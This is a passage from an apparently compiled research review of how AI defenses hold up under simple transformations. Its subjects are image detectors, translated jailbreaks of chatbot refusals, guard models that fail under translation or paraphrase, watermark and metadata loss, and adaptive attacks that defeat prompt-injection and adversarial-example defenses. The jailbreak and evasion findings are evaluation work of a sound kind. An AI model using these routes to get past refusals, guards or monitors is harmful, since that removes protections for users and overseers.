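Moderate compression weakens these detectors but doesn't break them. CuRe's performance hardly changes even at quality 30, but CuRe is the paper's own method, so the result needs an independent test. DRCT had the best overall accuracy in the tests by Li and colleagues, who had adapted it to their own collection. In this paper's tests, its accuracy started at 73%, and halving the image size lowered it by about ten points.

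Other new detectors show similar resistance. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that balanced accuracy on GenImage fell from 98.6% to 96.2% when compression quality dropped from 100 to 60. Unless the test first gave real and generated images the same compression history, some of that accuracy could come from differences in file format. On *DailyBench* (2026), which uses seven recent generators, a detector called FPD was 74% accurate on Stable Diffusion 3.5, 82% on FLUX.2 and 85% on Z-Image after heavy compression at quality 50. Strong blur lowered the accuracy of several competing detectors by more than ten percentage points.

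*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Boulila, Qu and Li, 2026) describes a public contest that used 108,750 real images and 185,750 AI images from 42 generators, with 36 transformations. The organizers ranked the 20 teams that submitted valid final entries by AUROC over altered and unaltered images together. This rewards robustness, but the combined score doesn't show whether a detector handles every transformation moderately well or fails on a few.

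The choice of test pictures can affect a detector's accuracy as much as the transformation does. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tests DDA and GAPL on a version of GenImage corrected for compression. DDA averaged 90.6% accuracy and GAPL 91.7% over 14 settings of compression, resizing and blur. On AIGIBench, DDA's accuracy had fallen from 85% to 74% at compression quality 50. Shrinking the AIGIBench pictures had little effect on GAPL's accuracy, but enlarging the GenImage pictures to twice their size lowered it to 88.2%.

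## Tests of refusals and guard models under translation and rewording

Most of the training that teaches language models to refuse dangerous requests has been in English. In 2023, researchers began testing whether a model would answer the same requests when they were translated into another language. These tests are harder to score than tests of detectors, which return a number, because someone has to decide whether the model's written answer is harmful, harmless or meaningless. That decision can affect the result more than the translation does.

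### Low-resource languages in 2023

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. The researchers grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages used to train most language models. A high-resource language makes up more than 1% of the archive and a low-resource language less than 0.1%. The table gives the share of requests that got an unsafe answer when the researchers sent only the translation.

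| Language | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.9% | 10.2% |
| At least one of the languages | 44.8% | 27.3% |

The last row applies to someone who tries every language and needs only one unsafe answer. The other rows also apply to people who aren't trying to get past a defense. A Bengali speaker who writes in Bengali isn't transforming the input, but ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of the Bengali requests.

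Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, reported a much higher figure. They machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of the requests in at least one of four low-resource languages, compared with 1% in English. The rates for the individual languages were 53% for Zulu, 43% for Scots Gaelic, 29% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani. For Bengali, which both studies tested on the same version of GPT-4, the rates were close, at 13.3% and 12.7%, so the headline figures differ mainly because of the choice of languages and the method of counting.

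A rise from 1% to 53% is a break by any reasonable threshold, at least if a chatbot that accepts requests in Zulu is also supposed to refuse harmful ones. Translation mattered less when combined with another attack. When Deng and colleagues added a jailbreak instruction from a public website, ChatGPT's unsafe rate in English reached 72%, and using other languages added only nine percentage points.

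### The same requests in 2026

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 newer models. Each model answered every request twice in each of 10 languages, for a total of 81,900 answers. The table gives each model's unsafe rate in low-resource languages minus its rate in high-resource languages, which here include English. A negative number means the model was safer in the low-resource languages.

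| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

In 2023 the gap was 10.6 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 for GPT-4. Lee and colleagues write that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now within one point. Their figures support this for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a gap of 2.8 points. Ten models average about −0.2, and the other three have large gaps. Two of those three are small open models that anyone can still download and run, so the gap has closed for many leading models but not for every model in use.

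The replication's significance tests are hard to follow. Lee and colleagues mark Qwen's gap of 1.5 points as statistically significant but not Llama 3.1's gap of 17.4, although they collected the same number of answers from both models. The sizes of the gaps are therefore more informative than the significance labels.

A small gap also doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a model that failed equally often in every language would have a gap of zero. Across all 13 models, 24.5% of answers in low-resource languages were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in high-resource languages. The gap doesn't show what an attacker could gain by trying several languages either, because the replication doesn't repeat the "at least one language" count that gave 27.3% for GPT-4.

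Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that some models give unsafe answers most often in English. They collected 1.9 million answers to the MultiJail requests from 61 model configurations, repeating each request 10 times. English had the highest unsafe rate for 22 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Many configurations are the same model with a different randomness setting, so counting models is more informative. Six of 16 models did worst in English, and four of the six were Grok models.

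Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, averaged over its 16 configurations. Translating a request into Bengali would therefore have made a harmful answer less likely. This is poor robustness, because it comes from a high failure rate in English. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Zhang and colleagues cannot explain why English was sometimes less safe, but they found the same pattern in a second collection of requests, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English.

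They also found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on another. A user who asks repeatedly may therefore get an answer to a request that the model refused in a single test run.

In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) ran a smaller test in four African languages, sending 47 machine-translated MultiJail requests to seven commercial models. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model gave harmful answers least often in English, but with so few requests, the differences between languages were not significant for any single model.

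Marx and Dunaiski overstate how much safeguards have improved for Swahili. They compare their results with a rate of 83.49% that they attribute to the 2023 study, but a rate that high fits only the tests that added a jailbreak instruction. For plain translated requests, ChatGPT averaged 14.92% across the three low-resource languages and 28.25% in Bengali alone, so its Swahili rate was at most 16.5% (3 × 14.92 − 28.25). Most models have still improved on plain Swahili requests, but by much less than the comparison suggests.

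MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on it or on similar requests. The main part of *ROK-FORTRESS* offers a partial check, with 1,235 tasks in English and Korean. When Lee and colleagues reduced each task to a short, direct request, 14 models complied 9.6% of the time on average. Five closed models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, but five open models complied 6.0 points more often. Four of those open models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4 and Qwen 3) showed no extra weakness in low-resource languages on MultiJail, but that result may not carry over to new requests.

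The original tasks also contained jailbreak tactics such as role-play. With those included, translation into Korean lowered the average harm score by about 10 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that people had refined the English wording by trial and error, and that translation made it less effective. Because translation weakened the attack in this case, a test of translated jailbreaks would make the models' refusals look stronger than they are.

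### What distorts the rates

The scoring method alone can determine whether an attack appears to succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 50 requests in low-resource languages on each of three models. A scorer that looks for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the 150 cases as successful attacks, a scoring model trained for the task counted 62.7%, and a stricter third method counted 2.7%. The first two methods ranked translation first among eight attacks, and the third ranked it last. Vicuna, an older open model, translated 31 of the 50 requests back into English without answering them. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) had already found that existing scoring methods greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgment.

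This problem affects the 2023 findings less because both teams put meaningless or irrelevant answers in a separate category. For Hmong, Yong and colleagues labeled 29% of GPT-4's answers harmful and 67% unclear. Counting every answer except refusals as a success would have given a rate of 95%. Even an on-topic harmful answer may be of limited use. Yong and colleagues noticed that English answers obtained with a jailbreak instruction were more detailed than those obtained through low-resource languages, possibly because GPT-4 writes better in English. The rates for plain translation don't measure whether someone could act on the answer.

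Mistranslation can change the request before the model reads it. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to check 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and 11% had notable problems or worse. One translation turned hot-wiring a car into warming a car. Answering that question is not a safety failure, so it can't be fairly compared with how a model responds to the correct version. But across the whole collection, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a particular request was to refuse in a particular language. Bad translations distort some individual results but probably not the overall pattern.

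Some of the English requests were also harmless. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate them, it rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, including one about protecting a credit card from criminals. A model that refuses such a request gets undeserved credit for safety.

Automated judges can be less reliable outside English. In samples of 30 answers per language, the average agreement between GPT-5.2's safety verdicts and those of two human evaluators was 0.96 in English and 0.73 in both Chinese and Bengali, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Switching the judge to Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised GPT-4o-mini's overall unsafe rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. The choice of judge may not affect the gap between languages if each judge is equally strict in all of them, but gaps of a fraction of a percentage point are too small to interpret.

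Answer length also complicates comparisons between languages, because many benchmarks, including *ROK-FORTRESS*, score an answer by how many harmful details it contains, and shorter answers have room for fewer. The Korean answers were about half as long as the English ones in characters but longer in tokens. Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with a yes-or-no score for harm, and the Korean answers were still rated less harmful.

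A low harm score can also reflect general caution. Models refused even harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often. Grok did worse in English than in low-resource languages, and Zhang and colleagues considered whether this was instead because it failed to understand those languages. They found signs of this in only 2.2% of its answers, too few to explain the difference.

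### Guard models in African languages

A guard model gives a verdict rather than an answer, so vague answers can't inflate its failure rate in the same way. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models on conversations between a user and an AI assistant. To create these, experts in six African countries first wrote questions about health, politics, religion and other subjects. For each question, language models generated a safety policy, one conversation that followed it and one that broke it. The researchers then machine-translated everything into 10 African languages and discarded translations with low quality scores.

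The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed violations and false alarms. A perfect score is 100.

| Guard model | All in English | Conversation translated, policy in English | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard (8B) | 37 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82 | 68 | 75 |
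| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95 | 81 | 52 |

Seven of the eight guards did worse in African languages. The middle column is closest to a simple transformation, because a user chooses the language of the conversation while the operator writes the policy. Translating the conversation lowered the largest guard's score by 14 points, and translating the policy as well lowered it by another 30. An operator can avoid the second drop by keeping the policy in English.

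PolyGuard's score was stable but low. If about half of the conversations break the policy, as the way the test was built suggests, a guard that flagged every conversation would score about 67. PolyGuard scored below that in every column, including English. PolyGuard and the other guards that apply fixed categories of harm were at a disadvantage because the test used policies written for particular countries.

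The size of the losses is uncertain because translation errors may have removed or created violations. Abdullahi and colleagues set a minimum quality score by having one native speaker of each of four languages check 20 examples, then applied the same minimum to the other languages. General-purpose models with no special safety training also lost accuracy, so part of the loss is probably due to models understanding the other languages less well. DeepSeek-3.1, for example, fell from 98 in English to 81 when both parts were translated.

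A newer guard did much better on translated requests. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a small guard on 13 languages, chosen so that training on each would also help with related languages. Averaged over six test sets, the larger version had an F1 score of 86 in English and between 83 and 86 in 11 low-resource languages that were not in its training data. This is evidence that a small model trained on a few languages can fix the weakness, but it comes from a company that sells such guards, and both the training and test data were machine-translated. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test that was not produced by translation, the same guard scored only 57. Some results were also weaker than the average, such as a drop from 78 in English to 69 in Thai on one of the six test sets.

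### Verdicts that flip when an answer is reworded

Rewording within one language can also change how a guard model classifies text. Character-level edits have defeated several commercial and open filters, but software can often undo such edits before the text reaches the filter, as it did for AI-text detectors.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) reworded a language model's answers rather than its users' requests. Each guard model gives an answer a safety score from 0 to 1 and classifies it as safe if the score is above 0.5. In one example, a guard gave one polite refusal a score of 0.98 and another 0.41, so it classified the second as unsafe. Such rewording is closer to incidental processing than to an attack, because a model may phrase the same answer differently each time.

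The researchers generated several paraphrases of each answer and used a language model to discard those that changed the meaning. They counted a flip if at least one paraphrase got the opposite verdict. The table groups the answers by original score as confidently safe (at least 0.75), confidently unsafe (at most 0.25) or ambiguous. The last two columns give the average of the three groups before and after retraining.

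| Guard model | Confidently safe | Ambiguous | Confidently unsafe | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.3% | 83% | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.8% | 77% | 75% | 51% | 18% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 0.1% | 24% | 60% | 28% | 9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 0.8% | 49% | 36% | 28% | 15% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.6% | 50% | 39% | 30% | 16% |
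| ShieldGemma (2B) | 0.5% | 51% | 53% | 35% | 7% |

The averages give each group equal weight, however few answers it contains, so they are easy to misread. If 95% of answers were confidently safe, 4% ambiguous and 1% confidently unsafe, Llama Guard's larger version would flip on about 4% of all answers, not 45%. Flips among confidently unsafe answers are the most worrying because they would let harmful text through, but those groups were probably small, since their flip rates are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%. The rates also depend on the number of paraphrases, because each one is another chance to flip the verdict.

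To retrain a guard, Pinneri and Louizos chose one target score for each set of paraphrases and adjusted the guard until all of them scored close to it. Using the average score as the target reduced flips sharply but made the guards less accurate, because it pushed most scores toward "safe". The researchers therefore chose a lower target when a few paraphrases had scored much safer than the rest. With this method, accuracy on a separate set of human-labeled answers rose by one to three points for five of the six guards and hardly changed for the sixth. Even after retraining, both versions of ShieldGemma judged fewer than half of those answers correctly.

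Pinneri and Louizos also rewrote answers in styles absent from the retraining, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, and concluded that the improvement carried over. Their figures for Llama Guard and Granite Guardian are mixed. Among answers the guards had confidently called unsafe, flips fell from 58% to 37% for Llama Guard and from 20% to 17% for Granite Guardian. Among answers they had confidently called safe, flips rose from 6% to 10% for Llama Guard and from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian. The retrained guards were therefore less likely to let unsafe text through in unfamiliar styles, but more likely to block harmless text.

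## Observations of deployed systems

Platforms and users, rather than benchmark researchers, choose the transformations once a product is in use, usually without thinking of a defense. Most of the evidence from this setting comes from small tests that journalists and fact-checkers ran through public websites.

### Provenance metadata

Many AI companies attach a signed record of origin, called a Content Credential, to the files their models produce. These records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and can name the software that made or edited the file. A cryptographic signature ties the record to the file's exact bytes, so re-encoding the file or taking a screenshot breaks the link, as Kazempourradi and colleagues explain.

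The companies behind the C2PA standard often call its metadata tamperproof, but this is true only in the sense that outsiders can't easily forge or alter it. Removing it is easy, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), when it joined C2PA's steering committee. Losing the metadata in processing is consistent with the claim that the signature is hard to fake, but it contradicts what technology companies told the public about being able to see on social media when content came from an AI model.

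For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it carried a Content Credential, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, and they had to open the video's description to see it. One clip is a small sample, but platforms process uploads automatically, so a similar clip posted the same way would probably have lost its credential too.

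Posting the clip removed the record of where it came from, even though nobody in this test was trying to hide its origin. This was a failure under incidental processing, and platforms could have avoided it by writing an updated record when they re-encoded the upload. OpenAI's software does this when a user edits a picture in ChatGPT, listing the edits and any change of file format. Google, Meta and Microsoft were all on C2PA's steering committee while their own platforms discarded the record.

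### Labels on social platforms

A platform can read a file's metadata on upload, show a label, and then discard the metadata. Counting labels therefore does not test whether the metadata survives.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran its first test of AI labeling in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and 169 of them (33%) received a correct label. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labeled only content from its own AI tool.

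For Indicator's second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), a reporter posted more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

These rates combine several kinds of failure. Sometimes the generator attaches no metadata, as seemed to be the case for files from Meta's website meta.ai. The metadata may also disappear before the platform looks for it, which could explain why the device used for the upload affected the result. And some platforms read the metadata but don't show it to users, according to Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind the standard. Only metadata loss on the way to the platform is a failure under a simple transformation,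 so Instagram's 86% rate of missing labels can't be used as a rate of such failures.

OpenAI does attach metadata to its content, so the results for that content help to separate the causes. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, summarizes the March audit in *AI disclosure on social media*. According to the summary, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled every image and video from OpenAI's models. Ordinary uploading therefore didn't prevent a label on those platforms when the generator had marked the file. But the label stays on the platform. If the platform removes the metadata and someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has no metadata to read.

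### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

OpenAI released a free detector of AI-written text on 31 January 2023 and withdrew it on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy. The launch announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), reported that on a set of difficult English texts, the classifier labeled 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written texts as likely AI-written.

Suppose a school had used the classifier to check 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI. At these error rates, the classifier would have flagged 52 AI essays and 72 human ones, so humans would have written 58% of the flagged essays. OpenAI warned against using the result as the main basis for a decision, and described the tool as very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters.

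OpenAI's withdrawal of its AI text classifier is weak evidence that simple transformations break deployed defenses. The classifier failed mainly because it was inaccurate on ordinary text. In OpenAI's own test, it missed about three quarters of the AI texts before anyone edited them. OpenAI warned that people could edit AI text to evade the classifier, but it published no detection rate for edited text. Krishna and colleagues found that paraphrasing hardly changed the classifier's detection of GPT-3.5's answers.

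### SynthID in use

Companies also use watermarks partly because metadata is fragile. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI noted that uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can destroy a Content Credential. It therefore added SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July.

Google has published more about SynthID's scale than about its failures. In *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, it said that SynthID had watermarked more than 20 billion items. Google DeepMind's technical paper, *SynthID-Image* (2025), reports state-of-the-art robustness to common image changes for SynthID-O, a variant Google offers to partners. The version in Google's own products may be more or less robust.

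Google presents SynthID as detectable after cropping or compression, while OpenAI's help page on provenance signals lists compression, cropping, noise and format conversion among the reasons its checker may find no watermark. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a watermark may survive a mild crop but not a severe one, but neither company gives the strength of cropping or compression at which detection starts to fail. In its help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Google tells people who check a screenshot to crop it tightly around the image "to get maximum accuracy". Leaving the rest of the screen in the picture presumably lowers accuracy, but the page gives no figure.

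Independent tests of the deployed system have mostly exposed a problem with how people access the detector. In January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph in which an activist appeared to be crying during her arrest. For The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), reporters asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to check the picture for SynthID. Gemini replied that Google's AI had probably generated or modified both the posted file and a copy that the reporters had cropped and re-encoded. When asked again after the story came out, Gemini called the picture authentic and didn't mention SynthID. In a third check, it reported that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI.

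Nobody outside the White House knows which program altered the picture, so the first answer may have been a false alarm, or the later ones may have missed a real watermark. If the first answer was right, the watermark survived cropping and re-encoding. Google couldn't reproduce the first result or explain the discrepancy. Cropping and compression can't explain it either, since the reporters asked about the same picture each time.

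Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) later identified one way in which Gemini gives wrong answers. Fact-checkers uploaded a real item and an AI-made one to each of four chats, in varying order. In every chat, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first item when asked about the second. Robustness tests therefore need a new chat for each file, because a person who uploads a watermarked picture and then a compressed copy in the same chat may get "watermarked" twice, even if compression has erased the mark.

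*MarkNull* (2026) reports a small test of SynthID, on 20 images and also through Gemini. The watermark withstood one existing removal method but failed against more advanced ones, which go well beyond simple transformations. A large independent test of the deployed watermark under JPEG compression, resizing and screenshots would better measure its everyday reliability.

### Failures without rates

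AI companies now disclose which changes can remove their marks. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can leave text without a detectable watermark, and that re-saving a file or taking a screenshot can remove its metadata. It gives no rates for any of these, so a user can't tell whether translation removes the watermark from 5% of texts or 95%.

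In a 2024 account of its provenance research, OpenAI described an unreleased text watermark as highly accurate and effective even against paraphrasing, but less robust against translation or rewording by another AI model. It concluded that bad actors could get around the watermark trivially, but gave no figures for any of these changes. OpenAI also reported on a detector for images from DALL·E 3, its image generator at the time. On unmodified images, the detector caught about 98% of those made by DALL·E 3 and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of those not made by AI. OpenAI said that compression and cropping had "minimal impact" and that other, unspecified changes could reduce performance, but again gave no figures.

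Platforms don't report how much AI content they fail to label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, for example, counts labeled items only if users saw or clicked the label, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Indicator's audits are useful because the reporters knew that every item they posted was AI-made and could count how many went unlabeled.

Outsiders can't always measure the missing rates. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose tools generate media. According to *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, seven companies appeared to have none, and only one company's detector recognized all the images from its own generator. Anthropic, which was not among the 13, offers its text watermark detector only to approved organizations, including independent researchers. Restricting access makes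 it harder for attackers to test their edits, but it limits who can check the company's claims.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. The marking must be as robust as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to *The EU's new AI labelling rules* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

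The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary way for companies to demonstrate compliance. By August, 82 organizations had signed the part about marking and detection. California's SB 942, in force since 2 August, covers AI providers with at least a million users. Tamim and Khan quote its requirement that a disclosure be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove".

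| Rule | Transformations it names | Minimum detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(2) | None | None |
| EU code of practice | Recompression, screenshots, format changes, cropping, resizing, rotation, printing and scanning, synonym replacement, look-alike letters, paraphrasing, translation there and back, and others | None |
| SB 942, removal requirement | None | None |

The code lists most of the simple transformations that researchers have used against watermarks, but it doesn't specify their strength, such as the JPEG quality level. It calls for low error rates without defining "low". Until recognized benchmarks exist, companies may use their own. They must document their testing and show it to the authorities on request, but the code doesn't require them to publish the results.

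A company's marking techniques have to meet the robustness requirement only in combination, not individually. For images, audio and video, the code normally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, on the grounds that neither is sufficient alone. This helps when a picture loses only one of them. On a platform that removes all metadata, however, the combination is only as robust as the watermark. This part of the code doesn't oblige platforms to preserve metadata. It encourages signatories that run platforms to do so, but the code defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary.

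Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it depends on the watermark alone. The code requires a watermark in texts longer than 200 tokens but states that it may be less reliable in shorter texts than in very long ones. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. In one laboratory test, the open-source implementation of SynthID-Text failed to detect most watermarks after the text was translated into French and back. Whether a similar failure in a deployed product would violate Article 50(2) depends on what regulators consider technically feasible.

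The code may make independent measurement easier. Signatories must give independent researchers, fact-checkers and the media free access to their detectors, with no limit on requests. A researcher could then test a detector on thousands of compressed, cropped or translated samples and publish the failure rates that the companies have left out.

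## Counts from the literature: how often defenses have failed

The best-known counts of broken AI defenses come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make an AI model misjudge them. Faint noise on a photograph of a cat, for example, might make an image classifier label it a dog. Developers have proposed many ways to make classifiers resist or detect such noise. More recently, researchers have also counted broken defenses for language models.

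Most or all of the defenses failed in each of the five counts below. But the totals come from adaptive attacks, so they don't measure how often simple transformations succeed.

### Five tallies of adaptive attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. Because they chose papers by date, the selection didn't depend on how strong a detector looked. An attacker who knew how the detectors worked could evade all ten. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

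They also ran a strong standard attack without adapting it to the detectors, and six of the ten were still much less effective than their developers had believed. Of the five tallies, this one comes closest to measuring failure without adaptation, but the attack still requires far more computation and knowledge than saving an image as a JPEG.

One detector was harder to beat. It runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags a picture if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures in the first adaptive attack. A redesigned attack fooled it 98% of the time, but on small color pictures the attack needed about five times as much distortion as one on an undefended classifier. People still couldn't see the distortion, but Carlini and Wagner say this detector was the only one of the ten they hadn't completely broken.

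*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested the defenses in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted papers that claimed their defense could withstand an attacker with full access to the model, excluding those with mathematical proofs. The attacks broke six defenses completely and one partly. One of the six was a detection method whose inventors said they hadn't intended it as a defense.

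The remaining two defenses performed as well as their developers claimed, partly because one was claimed to reach only 16% accuracy under a strong attack. A count of broken claims therefore favors developers who make modest claims, and a defense whose claim holds may still offer little protection.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) covers 13 defenses from three leading conferences. The researchers chose each defense to illustrate a distinct idea, and kept only one when they expected two to fail for the same reason. They circumvented all 13, meaning that they reduced accuracy well below the published figure, though not necessarily to zero. For most, accuracy fell to the level of a baseline model. The researchers state that they didn't choose which results to publish by outcome. The inventors of 12 defenses agreed that the attacks worked,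 and those of the other didn't reply.

Nearly all of the 13 papers included their own adaptive attack, compared with almost none in 2017 and about a third in 2018. Testing had improved, but the attacks were still too weak, often because the researchers reused one designed for a different defense.

The two more recent tallies cover language models. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses, which they call a "representative and practical subset". They used 100 test cases and AI agents built on two small models. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense. On one of the agents, the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time with no defense, so the higher rate reflects stronger attacks as well as failed defenses.

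Nasr and colleagues chose their 12 defenses to cover a wide range of techniques. PIGuard, a filter for prompt injection, did better than most, but the researchers' automated attack still succeeded against it 71% of the time. They followed each defense's own test procedure where they could, so the success rates aren't comparable across defenses. They also held a contest with more than 500 people. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a subset of the scenarios, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defense is sound.

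| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 detectors, from the first seven papers | All 10 evaded |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 defenses, all the eligible papers at one conference | 6 circumvented fully, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defenses, picked for variety | All 13 circumvented |
| Zhan and colleagues | 8 defenses, picked as representative | All 8 bypassed, above 50% success |
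| Nasr and colleagues | 12 defenses, picked for variety | All 12 bypassed, most above 90% success |

These totals can't simply be added together. Nicholas Carlini is an author of four of the five papers, so most of the totals come from one circle of unusually skilled attackers. The samples also overlap, since both language-model tallies include the technique of repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, and both appear to include the same detector from the company Protect AI.

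### When JPEG was the defense

Some of the defenses in these tallies were themselves simple transformations. Compression tends to remove protective noise from a photograph, and in 2017 several researchers hoped it would remove an attacker's noise too. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) concluded from preliminary tests that JPEG compression could "dramatically reduce" the effects of attacks.

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five ways to process pictures before classifying them. Three were cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression at quality 75, and reducing the number of color levels. The other two rebuilt each picture, either from randomly selected pixels of the original or from small patches of clean photographs. The attacker knew the classifier but didn't know that the pictures were processed. Without processing, nearly all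 the attacks worked. When the classifier averaged its predictions over 30 random crops, it labeled 40% to 60% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 76% of untouched ones.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the same operations with full knowledge of them, and accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest. To build an adversarial example, an attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's answer, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and repeats. JPEG's rounding blocks this calculation because most small changes vanish. Suppose g is the compression and f the classifier. A compressed picture looks almost the same as the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can use the approximation

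slope of f(g(x)) at x ≈ slope of f at g(x).

The attacker compresses the picture before running the classifier but calculates the next adjustment as if compression had changed nothing. Each adjustment is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. If the defense crops the picture at random, the attacker averages the calculation over many crops. Grebe and colleagues later used the same averaging method to harden VETO's protective noise.

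Carlini and Wagner had found a similar reversal with blurring. A slight blur corrected the classifier's answer for 80% of the weakest adversarial examples when the attacker didn't expect the blur. An attacker who accounted for it needed no more distortion than before. Paraphrasing, a defense for language models, failed in the same way. One of the eight defenses in Zhan and colleagues' tally reworded incoming text to disrupt carefully optimized attacks, but the researchers produced text that still worked after rewording.

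Whether JPEG compression is used as a defense or as an attack, it tends to remove noise unless the noise was designed to survive it, in which case it often fails. This is encouraging for developers of protective perturbations, but the attackers in these tests knew both the classifier and the processing, whereas a photographer has to guess which operations and which AI editor someone will use on a picture.

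### Results for simple transformations

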